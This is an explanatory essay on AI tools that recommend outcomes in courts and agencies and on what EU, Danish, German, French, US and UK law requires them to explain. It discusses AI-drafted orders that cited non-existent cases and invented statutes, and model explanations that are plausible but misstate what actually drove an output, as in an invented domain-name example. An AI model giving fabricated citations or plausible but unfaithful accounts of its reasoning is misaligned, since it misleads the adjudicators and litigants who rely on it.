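# Explanations of AI recommendations in legal and administrative decision-making

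## What counts as an explanation of a recommendation?

Courts and public agencies in several countries now use AI tools that read the papers in a case and propose how to resolve it. Some tools give an outcome, such as denying a claim, while others give a score or write a first draft of the ruling. Each of these outputs is a *recommendation* because the judge, tribunal member or official who decides the case (the *adjudicator*) may depart from it and is responsible for the decision either way.

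An explanation is what a tool supplies alongside a recommendation to help someone understand or check it. A tool may mark the words in the file that most influenced its model, or it may list facts, rules and past cases that bear on whether the outcome is right. A good legal reason for an outcome may not be the reason the tool recommended it, though the two look alike and people easily confuse them. A model can reach a correct outcome because of something no lawyer would cite, and the tool can still list sound authorities for that outcome.

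### What the tools do

In February 2026, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, began piloting Learned Hand, a tool from a start-up of the same name. It runs on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), six civil judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings (provisional decisions that a California judge can issue before a hearing). The contract costs about $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit a draft before they adopt it (*AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*).

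Accounts of the pilot conflict on whether judges use the tool in live cases. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing covers motions that judges have already decided, although the contract allows pending ones. Samantha Jessner, a judge in the pilot, told Wu in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that she asks the tool for the controlling authorities on a subject and uses AI to help draft rulings once she has decided, which sounds closer to everyday work. A litigant may have no way to find out whether a judge used AI, because the court's policy requires disclosure only when AI wrote the whole document.

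Learned Hand advertises that every output links to its source in the case file. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, told the Los Angeles Times that the software also checks each sentence of a draft order against the citations, so that judges can "see from particular sources where things are coming from". A judge can use these links to confirm that a cited case exists and supports the sentence, but not to establish that the case influenced the model's proposal to grant the motion rather than deny it. The court's evaluation of the tool doesn't test this either. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the court applies the standards it expects of law clerks, which are accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. A draft could meet all of these standards regardless of what led the model to its outcome.

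Nevada's employment agency wants AI to recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim in appeals over unemployment benefits. A Google system compares the hearing transcript with past cases and with state and federal law, then gives an appeals referee a recommended decision to verify, Route Fifty reported in *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). Officials expected the system to cut the time a referee needs to write a determination from several hours to five minutes in some cases, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The rollout was delayed because the system was less accurate than the agency wanted, The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A referee working at the faster pace can check little beyond what the system presents, so the quality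 of the review depends heavily on what the system includes.

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state body that pays weekly compensation to injured people, uses a model that makes recommendations by flagging claims that staff might suspend. The model scans medical notes, letters from health providers, imaging and transcripts of conversations between claimants and case managers. Staff have reviewed 2,117 flagged claims since June, according to Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*.

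Whether a draft ruling counts as a recommendation depends on whether the judge asks for it before or after deciding. The judges who spoke to Wu said that they decide first and then have the tool draft the ruling, in which case it is only writing up their decision, as a typist or clerk might. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, worries about the reverse order. He told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative ruling, whether written by a human clerk or by software, "greatly influences" the judge's position if it arrives before the judge has taken one.

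It is hard to say how common either practice is among judges. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 active US federal judges and got replies from 112 of them in December 2025. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. Among the 110 judges who answered the question about how they used AI, legal research was the most common use (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Very few reported the uses that matter most here. Five judges (4.5%) used AI to "inform decisions", two (1.8%) to "make decisions" and two (1.8%) to draft documents filed in cases.

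Fewer than one in four of the sampled judges replied, and those comfortable with AI may have been more likely to reply. Fifteen judges said they use some AI tool but answered two questions later that they do not use AI in their work, which suggests under-reporting. The figures for deciding and drafting may therefore be too low, and they are a year old.

### Who needs an explanation

The adjudicator has to adopt or reject the recommendation, often with little time. An explanation helps by pointing to material on the merits, such as the relevant clause in the statute, a witness's statement, or an earlier case that went the other way. *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (Branting, 2020) argues that transparency about a model's steps is generally useful to adjudicators and litigants only if the concepts involved are legally meaningful or grounded in the facts of the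 case. A neural network's numerical weights are neither, though an engineer verifying the system may want them.

A person affected by a decision wants to contest it or learn whether contesting it is worthwhile. Branting expects such a person to ask why the chance of success is so low and which further facts would raise it, but concedes that the evidence on what litigants without lawyers need from an explanation is only anecdotal. Agencies do not always supply even basic information. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps choose which benefit claims to review, and it keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. In the United States, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters that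 left out findings in the claimant's favour, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Veterans cannot tell from such letters which points they have already won.

A reviewing court relies largely on the adjudicator's written reasons and the record to check whether a decision was lawful. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, removed a Mississippi judge from a case over AI-assisted errors, as Overley reported in *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* (2026). A restraining order in the case had cited an appellate decision that does not exist, quoted invented statutory text and relied on declarations from fictitious people. The district court admitted that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool, but maintained that the errors were clerical and had not affected its core legal reasoning,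 according to the law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The appeals court did not accept this account of what produced the decision, and vacated a preliminary injunction in the case. A reader can find errors of this sort by comparing the order with the law and the record, without examining the model.

For developers looking for faults, it matters more that an explanation is accurate about the model than that it gives a good legal reason. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how marking the passages a model used helps developers tell whether it attended to the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, since the two faults need different repairs. The paper also considers a person disputing a model's decision in a legal setting, who might object that the model ignored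 a passage or that the marked passage should have led to a different result. Either objection is misdirected if the marks are wrong about what the model used.

### A domain-name case

In an invented case, Tarnwick Ltd makes walking boots and owns the trademark TARNWICK. Someone else registers the domain name tarnwick-outlet.com, and Tarnwick asks an administrative panel to transfer it. To succeed, Tarnwick must show that the name is confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. An AI tool processes the complaint and recommends transfer with probability 0.90.

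The number comes from *outcome prediction*, the task of predicting from the text of a case how an adjudicator decided or will decide it. A model trained on past complaints and their results estimates that a panel would order transfer in nine out of ten cases like this one. This estimate does not measure how well Tarnwick has proved any of the things it must show.

A *legal justification* gives reasons, drawn from the facts and the law, why the law permits or requires the outcome. In Tarnwick's case, the name contains the whole mark, and the holder has no licence and tried to sell the name to the mark's owner, so the policy's conditions hold and the panel should order transfer. A *causal explanation* identifies what in the input or the model produced the recommendation. In the same case, the model might have given 0.90 because the complaint names a law firm whose clients usually win, a reason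 nobody would put in a ruling.

Tools offer two forms of explanation, which correspond to this division at least in intention. A *highlight*, which belongs to causal explanation, is a part of the input text that some method marks because it influenced the model's output, such as the words "offered to sell" in Tarnwick's complaint. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a highlight of a text of *n* words as a list of *n* zeros and ones, with a one for each marked word. If the method marks 30 words in a 1,200-word complaint, the list has 30 ones and 1,170 zeros. It doesn't record why a word mattered or which legal condition it bears on. *Supporting evidence*, which supplies material for a legal justification, consists of facts, rules or past cases that a tool shows because they bear on whether the outcome is right, such as an earlier decision to transfer a name made of a trademark plus the word "shop".

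Two further terms describe how good an explanation is. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reports what produced the model's output. A highlight on the words "offered to sell" is faithful only if those words pushed the model towards transfer. *Plausibility* is how convincing a human reader finds the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. A panellist will probably find the highlight convincing, because an offer to sell a name to the owner of the mark is a familiar sign of bad faith.

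For Tarnwick's complaint, the two explanations might look like this, with the highlighted words in bold. The case and the earlier decisions are fictional.

| What Tarnwick must show | The complaint, with influential words marked | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similarity | "The disputed name **contains the mark** in full and adds only the word **outlet**." | Fact: the name is the mark plus a generic word. Rule: the policy's paragraph on similarity. Earlier decision: a panel transferred a name made of a mark plus "shop". |
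| No legitimate interest | "The holder is **not a licensee** and has never traded under the name." | Fact: no licence. Rule: the policy's paragraph on legitimate interests. Earlier decision: a panel found no interest where the holder had neither a licence nor a business of that name. |
| Bad faith | "In March the holder **offered to sell** the name to the complainant for **$9,000**." | Fact: the offer and its price. Rule: the policy's paragraph on bad faith. Earlier decision: a panel inferred bad faith from a similar offer. |

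The rows make the highlights look somewhat better than they are. A highlighting method marks words where they appear in the text, and the panellist has to work out that "not a licensee" bears on legitimate interest. The evidence list already includes those connections. Some systems include them by first predicting *factors*, legally meaningful fact patterns that strengthen or weaken one side's case, and then predicting the outcome from these factors.

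Both columns would satisfy most readers. Suppose, though, that the 0.90 came mostly from the line naming Tarnwick's lawyers at the top of the complaint. Substituting another firm's name lowers the probability to 0.55, while deleting the offer to sell lowers it only to 0.88. Neither column mentions the firm. The highlights are therefore unfaithful, perhaps because the marking method only approximates the model. The evidence list may be legally sound, but a separate search could have assembled it after the model produced its number, and a panellist would be wrong to read it as the tool's reasons.

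Branting observed that systems predicting the outcomes of domain-name disputes, human-rights cases and veterans' appeals relied on statistical features of the text, such as the frequency of short word sequences, or on metadata and other features unrelated to the merits. Branting warned that explanations constructed afterward by a separate method may mislead users about the actual basis of a prediction and so raise due process problems.

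Some systems are designed to rule this out. One component selects the words to highlight, and a second receives only those words, so the rest of the text cannot reach it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that even this design does not settle what a highlight conveys. On film reviews, they trained another classifier to predict such a system's verdict from the positions of the highlighted words alone. It was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, where chance would give 50%. They concluded that nothing in the design prevents the second component from using the pattern of highlights instead of the text, but they did not take the result as proof that it does.

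The difference matters in practice to the holder of tarnwick-outlet.com. Suppose he has an email in which Tarnwick asked him to name a price. The email answers the point about bad faith in either column of the table, and a panellist who reads it might well reject the recommendation. But it doesn't address the law firm's name, and he has no reason to object to the name's influence, because neither explanation indicates that it had any.

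## What does the law require an explanation to say?

If a European public agency had decided the tarnwick-outlet.com case with the tool's help, the domain's holder could demand the agency's reasons but might still never learn about the law firm's name. The duty to give reasons, which is decades old, concerns what the official relied on. Newer rules address how a tool reached its output, but the strongest of them applies mainly where no human really decided.

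### The duty to give reasons

Most European countries require public authorities to give reasons for at least some of their decisions, so that the person affected can judge whether to appeal and a court can review the decision. The duty is the same whether an official worked alone or with software.

In Denmark, the duty to give reasons appears in sections 22 to 24 of the Act on Public Administration. A written decision must come with reasons unless it gives the party everything they asked for, and a party given an oral decision can request written reasons. The reasons must cite the legal rules, state the main considerations that determined any exercise of discretion and, where necessary, briefly set out the facts the authority treated as essential. For example, a Danish parent who looks after a sick child at home can claim lost earnings if the illness is serious, chronic or long-term. A municipality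 that refuses must cite that provision, identify the illness and explain why it does not qualify. Officials may use standard wording for common types of case, but they must relate it to the individual's circumstances.

Danish law also requires reasons to be truthful, meaning that they correctly state the grounds for the decision. Suppose an official refuses the parent's claim because a tool scored it low, then writes in the decision letter that the illness is not serious. The letter may contain a sound legal justification and still misreport why the claim failed. Lawyers disagree about whether the sound justification is enough.

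Germany's Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 requires an authority to state, in any written or electronic decision, the essential facts and legal grounds that led to it. Section 39 waives this requirement for decisions issued in bulk or with the help of automatic equipment, if the individual case does not call for reasons. A contested benefit claim normally does call for them, so the waiver probably matters little for the tools discussed here. Under section 35a, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a statute allows it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement.

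France has no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions. A 1979 statute, now part of the code on relations between the public and the administration, requires written reasons for listed types of unfavourable decision, including penalties and the refusal of a benefit to which a person is legally entitled. The reasons must set out the considerations of law and fact on which the decision rests.

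For algorithms, though, French law is more demanding than Danish or German law. Since a 2016 statute, an authority that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing must disclose this in the decision and explain the processing to the person on request. A 2017 decree lists what the explanation must cover:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it processed, and where they came from;
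- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the person's own situation;
- the operations that the processing carried out.

The authority must provide all this in intelligible form, though it may withhold legally protected secrets. Because the list starts with the algorithm's contribution, it also covers decisions that an official made with an algorithm's help. The list suits a formula that computes a benefit from income and household size, but it suits a language model badly because none of the model's billions of weights corresponds to a legal condition.

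France's Constitutional Council added a limit in 2018, when it reviewed a law that allowed fully automated administrative decisions. An authority must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in their case. It therefore cannot rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation. A model whose weights stay fixed after training does not obviously fall under that ban, but an authority might still be unable to explain it in the required detail.

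Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, and those reasons must include the factual and legal considerations that determined the decision. National courts have a comparable duty under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to a fair trial as requiring judgments to state adequate reasons.

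These duties concern what determined the decision, not merely what could support it. But because the decision is the authority's, an official who relied on a recommendation can meet the usual standard by setting out the law and the facts, without knowing what led the tool to its output. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, examined how the duty applies to EU bodies that use AI. It found the duty a useful starting point that leaves several matters unclear, and concluded that neither data-protection law nor the draft Act filled the gaps.

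### The phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection statute, gives a person subject to automated decision-making the right to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation responsible for processing the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

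An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The firm later gave CK a score, which it said it had calculated by weighting certain socio-demographic data equally. That score showed very good credit, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal.

Austria's data-protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more, and lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused because it thought the firm had already done enough, although the firm had sent CK nothing further. CK challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to disclose to her.

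According to the expert, the firm would have to disclose at least the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the firm would also have to list the scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court thought the right would be useless without some such check, since any company could send a false explanation. It asked the Court of Justice how much information CK could demand.

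In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The court reasoned that the right exists so that people subject to an automated decision can give their point of view and contest the outcome, and that they cannot do either properly without understanding what led to it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot refuse to explain on the ground that its system is complicated.

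The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For instance, the firm might tell her that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract. Replacing the name of Tarnwick's lawyers and seeing the probability fall from 0.90 to 0.55 gives the same kind of information.

The words "actually applied" matter because CK had received a clear account of what seems to have been a different calculation. If the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch, the firm would have to explain why the two results differed and how it had obtained the one that led to the refusal. The GDPR thus requires a faithful causal explanation, and a plausible account of equal weighting is not enough.

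CK's right to receive the explanation is stronger than her means of checking it. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list and left the Vienna court to decide what would be enough. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty as covering which data the firm used and how it used them, but does not mention any right to the material needed to check the explanation.

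A company that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret must give that part to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and may order full disclosure, partial disclosure or a form of disclosure that protects the secret. The person must receive at least some information. The Court held that EU law precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case. The same procedure applies where an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

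In principle, an authority or judge who has the formula and the data could rerun the calculation and compare the result with what the company told the customer. The Vienna court had asked about this kind of independent check. The Court of Justice answered only that the authority or court receives the material to decide how much of it the person may see. It did not require either of them to test whether the explanation is true.

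### When a human acts on a score

All this applies only if there is an automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR defines one as a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dun & Bradstreet only supplied an assessment, and the phone operator refused the contract. The Court of Justice had already dealt with this arrangement in December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21.

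SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and gave a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the weights. It argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan.

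The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have the information but no duty to give it, and the lender would have no access to it. The same problem arises when an agency buys a tool from a software company and the agency's officials see only the tool's recommendation.

*SCHUFA* concerned private contracts, but its broad reading of "decision" should also apply to an agency whose officials routinely adopt a score. The Court set no threshold for how often they must do so. A high rate of agreement is not enough to settle the matter, because an adjudicator who accepts 95 recommendations out of 100 may be deferring to the tool, or may have studied each file and agreed with a tool that is usually right. Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, the test is whether human oversight is meaningful, which requires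 someone with the authority and competence to change the decision to consider all the relevant data. It is doubtful that a referee who spent five minutes on a determination, as Nevada hoped, would meet this test if the GDPR applied there.

If the adjudicator weighs the case independently, Article 22 does not apply, and the person no longer has a clear right to an explanation of the logic. Article 15 grants this information "at least" in cases of automated decision-making, so a person could argue that it is owed in other cases too. The person still has the ordinary right of access to their personal data. In *Dun & Bradstreet* the Court treated a credit profile that the firm had generated as personal data, so a person may be able to obtain a score even when a human made the decision.

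The holder of tarnwick-outlet.com might then learn of the 0.90 and read the adjudicator's reasons about bad faith, but neither would reveal the effect of the law firm's name. Even the full right might not cover that effect, because the Court framed the explanation around the use of the person's own data, and the name of the opponent's lawyers is not obviously data about the holder. Oversight is weaker still when a court rather than an agency uses the tool, because under the GDPR data-protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

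### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, partly closes this gap. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies to decisions that a deployer (the organisation using a system) takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision does not have to be fully automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

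Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes tools that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts, and tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 6 exempts a listed system that does not materially influence the outcome, for example because it only improves the result of completed human work. Article 86 therefore covers a tool that proposes a ruling to a judge, but may not cover one that only edits the ruling after the judge has decided.

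An account of the system's "role" could contain little detail. An agency might write that the tool compared the file with past cases and recommended refusal, and that a referee reviewed and adopted the recommendation. This would tell the claimant that a recommendation existed, which claimants often do not know, but not what produced it. The *Dun & Bradstreet* standard of what was "actually applied" comes from a different statute, and no Court of Justice ruling has applied it to Article 86. The article also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already grant the right. A commentary that the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc published before the Act's adoption questioned what the provision adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but argued that it could still be useful. The provision adds most clearly to existing rights when a human really makes the decision.

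Read literally, the Act has required courts and agencies to comply with the right to an explanation in Article 86 since 2 August 2026, its general date of application (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*). In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal, moves Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, describes the postponed requirements in the same way. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment neither changed nor postponed it.

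Courts and agencies can probably resist such a request for now, however. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A claimant could answer that Annex III identifies the systems well enough without it. The amended Article 111 is harder to get around. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act binds its operators only once the design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Every tool in use today was in service before December 2027. If courts count as public authorities, as seems likely, the practical dates are these:

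| Tool that a court or agency uses | When Article 86 binds it |
|---|---|
| New type or model, first marketed or put into service from 2 December 2027 | From first use |
| Older tool whose design changes significantly from 2 December 2027 | From the change |
| Older tool with an unchanged design | By 2 August 2030 |

The deadline depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, so an agency that buys an existing product in 2028 could still have until 2030. The postponement also weakens Article 86 indirectly, because it delays the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case (Section 3) and suppliers' duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output (Section 2). Until those duties apply, a claimant may not know to ask for an explanation, and the agency may not have the information to give one.

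### A secret score in Wisconsin

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's right. In the best-known case on the subject, *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against a defendant who wanted to see how a risk-assessment tool worked. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report contained scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

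The tool's maker, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated due process because he could not check the accuracy of information the court had used to sentence him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed because Loomis had the scores and could verify the inputs, which were his own answers to a questionnaire and public records of his criminal history. Under EU law, checking the inputs and learning how the system used them are separate rights, and the Court of Justice expressly distinguished them in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

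The Wisconsin court did restrict the use of the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Pre-sentence reports must also warn in writing, among other things, that the maker's secrecy claim prevents disclosure of how the scores are calculated, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

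The court accepted a legal justification from the judge in place of a causal explanation of the score. That protects a defendant only if the score did not influence the judge anyway. Loomis's trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody could test that statement. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

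*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to review it in 2017. France's data-protection statute takes the opposite approach, forbidding courts to base any decision that assesses a person's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality.

### Judges in the United Kingdom

UK public bodies have no general statutory duty to give reasons, but many specific statutes impose one, and courts expect fuller reasons as the consequences grow more serious. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 9 October, is the current policy on judges' own use of AI. It guides senior judges, the court service and the Ministry of Justice, but gives litigants no right to an explanation. It says AI is to "support but not replace" judicial decision-making, under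 strict safeguards and robust testing. Pilots so far include document summarisation and transcription, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026).

The statement bars AI tools from deciding the outcome of a case or replacing a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion, as Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reported. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, and "remains fully accountable". A steering group under Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, oversees the development, piloting and deployment of tools. Separate guidance for individual judges, which the judiciary updated in October 2025, also makes them personally responsible for all material produced in their name, a point Birss stressed in remarks quoted in UK Human Rights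 Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025). Under the same guidance, judges generally need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a litigant may see only the written reasons.

Personal responsibility gives a judge a strong motive to check a draft, but how well the check works depends on what the judge already knows. In 2023, Birss became the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT for part of a judgment. He said that he took full personal responsibility for the text and that he "knew the answer" to the task he had given the tool. A judge who reads a recommendation before forming a view has no answer of their own to check it against.

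## Is a valid legal justification enough?

A judge who has not reached their own answer can still check whether a draft's reasons are legally valid. Henrik Palmer Olsen and Jacob Livingston Slosser, legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen, and their co-author Thomas Hildebrandt argue that a sound legal justification is enough to satisfy the duty to give reasons. If an agency's letter contains one, they see no need for the law to also require an explanation of what led the AI tool to its recommendation.

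### The argument from ordinary reasons

They argue that reasons exist so that the person affected can contest a decision and a court can review it. The rest of their argument, restated in *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), builds on that purpose.

A decision letter that connects the facts to the law, and both to the outcome, serves its purpose well. One example is a claim under Danish law for earnings lost while looking after a sick child. If a refusal explains how the child's illness differs from those the authority treats as serious, the parent knows what to challenge, perhaps with a letter from a specialist. A complete account of the computation would be much less useful, because it would not show why the child's illness leads to a refusal under the law.

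The last step of the argument is a comparison with human decision-makers. Nobody expects a municipality to explain a refused claim by describing the caseworker's brain activity, education or career. Legal decisions have never required this information, so by the same logic they don't require a model's weights. An agency that uses AI should meet the same standard of reason-giving as a human, "no more, no less". The agency then remains fully responsible for the decision, however it produced the draft, and people can question the decision in ordinary language.

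The three scholars limit the claim to agencies that decide many similar cases on paper and look to their own past decisions, as in benefits, land use or consumer complaints. They concede that harder cases may need more. They also concede that the existing standard allows vague, boilerplate letters, and that holding AI to it could entrench such letters.

### The administrative Turing test

To check that a tool meets the human standard, they propose a test modelled on Alan Turing's. In Turing's version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The administrative version would run like this:

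1. A caseworker and the AI system each draft a decision, with reasons, in the same case.
2. A senior official receives both drafts without knowing who wrote which.
3. The official picks the draft that decides the case more convincingly and explains it better to the citizen, then finalises and signs it.
4. The signed decision joins the data from which the system learns.

Drafting every case twice saves no labour. A variant that takes less work splits the caseload at random, so that caseworkers draft some decisions and the system drafts the others. Either way, the system keeps learning from decisions drafted by people. Without these, it would keep reproducing old practice and might never reflect, for instance, a change in how doctors diagnose a childhood illness.

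The proposal sets no pass mark. If the official picks the system's draft in 101 of 200 cases, an experienced reader has found its drafts about as good as the caseworkers', without deferring to the machine or distrusting it. That result is useful, but it measures only how plausible the drafts are. The official compares two texts about one file, so the test doesn't show how the system would have treated the same family if one detail had been different. When the two drafts propose opposite outcomes, the quality of the writing may also decide the case.

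### Sound reasons for either outcome

Legal reasons protect people best when the law allows only one outcome. If a benefit ends at 18 and the child is 19, refusal is correct whatever led the tool to recommend it. The parent can check the refusal letter against the statute.

Many claims are less clear. A child might have two seizures a month despite taking medication. One letter could grant the claim because the seizures are frequent and will continue for years. Another could refuse it because the child attends school normally and recovers within minutes. Both would cite the right provision and state true facts, and a language model can write either on request. The parent can dispute the refusal's reading of "serious", but a court that finds both readings reasonable will let the refusal stand.

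Developers have concentrated on a different weakness, which is that language models tend to cite irrelevant or non-existent provisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a system for Polish public-procurement appeals that drafts an outcome (upheld, dismissed or partially upheld) with a justification in the style of the appeal board's own rulings. The designers restricted the justification to provisions and facts that the system had already extracted. This reduces the risk of invented law, but it doesn't establish that the extracted facts, rather than something else in the file, led to the outcome. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the general point in discussing models that explain people's choices in psychological terms: a fluent rationale shows that a model can generate rationales, but not that it has identified what drove the decision.

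Review can also fail for reasons unrelated to the letter's quality. Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's unemployment tool and relays experts' warning that a state court hearing a further appeal cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Courts defer to the referee, especially on disputed facts and witness credibility, because they assume that the referee weighed the evidence. If the referee only signed the tool's draft, the court defers even though no one weighed the evidence.

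Reasons help the person who wants to appeal, but having to give them can also improve the decision. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, an English court observed that having to give reasons "concentrates the mind" and so makes the decision more likely to be supported by the evidence. An official who receives finished reasons from a tool loses most of that benefit.

### The comparison with neurons

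Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, agree that neurology is irrelevant, but deny that this helps the case for algorithms. They distinguish a causal account of an action from two kinds of reason for it. A *normative reason* is a fact that supports the action, and a *motivating reason* is what the person believed supported it and acted on. For example, someone who is lactose intolerant declines a slice of cake because she believes it contains milk. If the cake contains no milk, she had a motivating reason but no normative one, and a brain scan would reveal neither. They argue that administrative law requires motivating reasons, which an official can usually supply when asked but an inscrutable algorithm cannot.

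Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that an official's motives are inaccessible to others and may be unrelated to the decision's legal justification. They argue that the institution's justification is what counts, because an official speaks for the institution. If a system writes justifications as well as people do, they see no further requirement for it to meet.

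The dispute over whether a machine can have motives seems to me less important than a gap in the original comparison between weights and neurons. Both are useless to a claimant, but one can also ask which facts in the file the outcome depended on, which requires no knowledge of either. If the parent is a foreigner, for example, would the municipality have paid a Danish parent with the same file? Courts ask this about human employers and officials in discrimination cases. The answer is a causal explanation that any claimant can understand, and the argument about neurology is no reason to withhold it.

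### Reasons that came late and reasons that were false

In cases that did not involve AI, American courts have had to decide how closely an agency's stated reasons must match its real ones. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers exchange these shares for new stock on the same terms as other shareholders. It relied on principles of fairness that it believed the courts had established.

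The US Supreme Court held that the courts had established no such rule. The SEC had also argued to the Court that its experience of how much control managers have during a reorganisation justified the order. The Court declined to uphold the order on that basis, even if it was a valid one, because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the decision. An appeal court will affirm a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, but this does not apply to decisions that an agency makes using its own judgment. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time based on its experience and the statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

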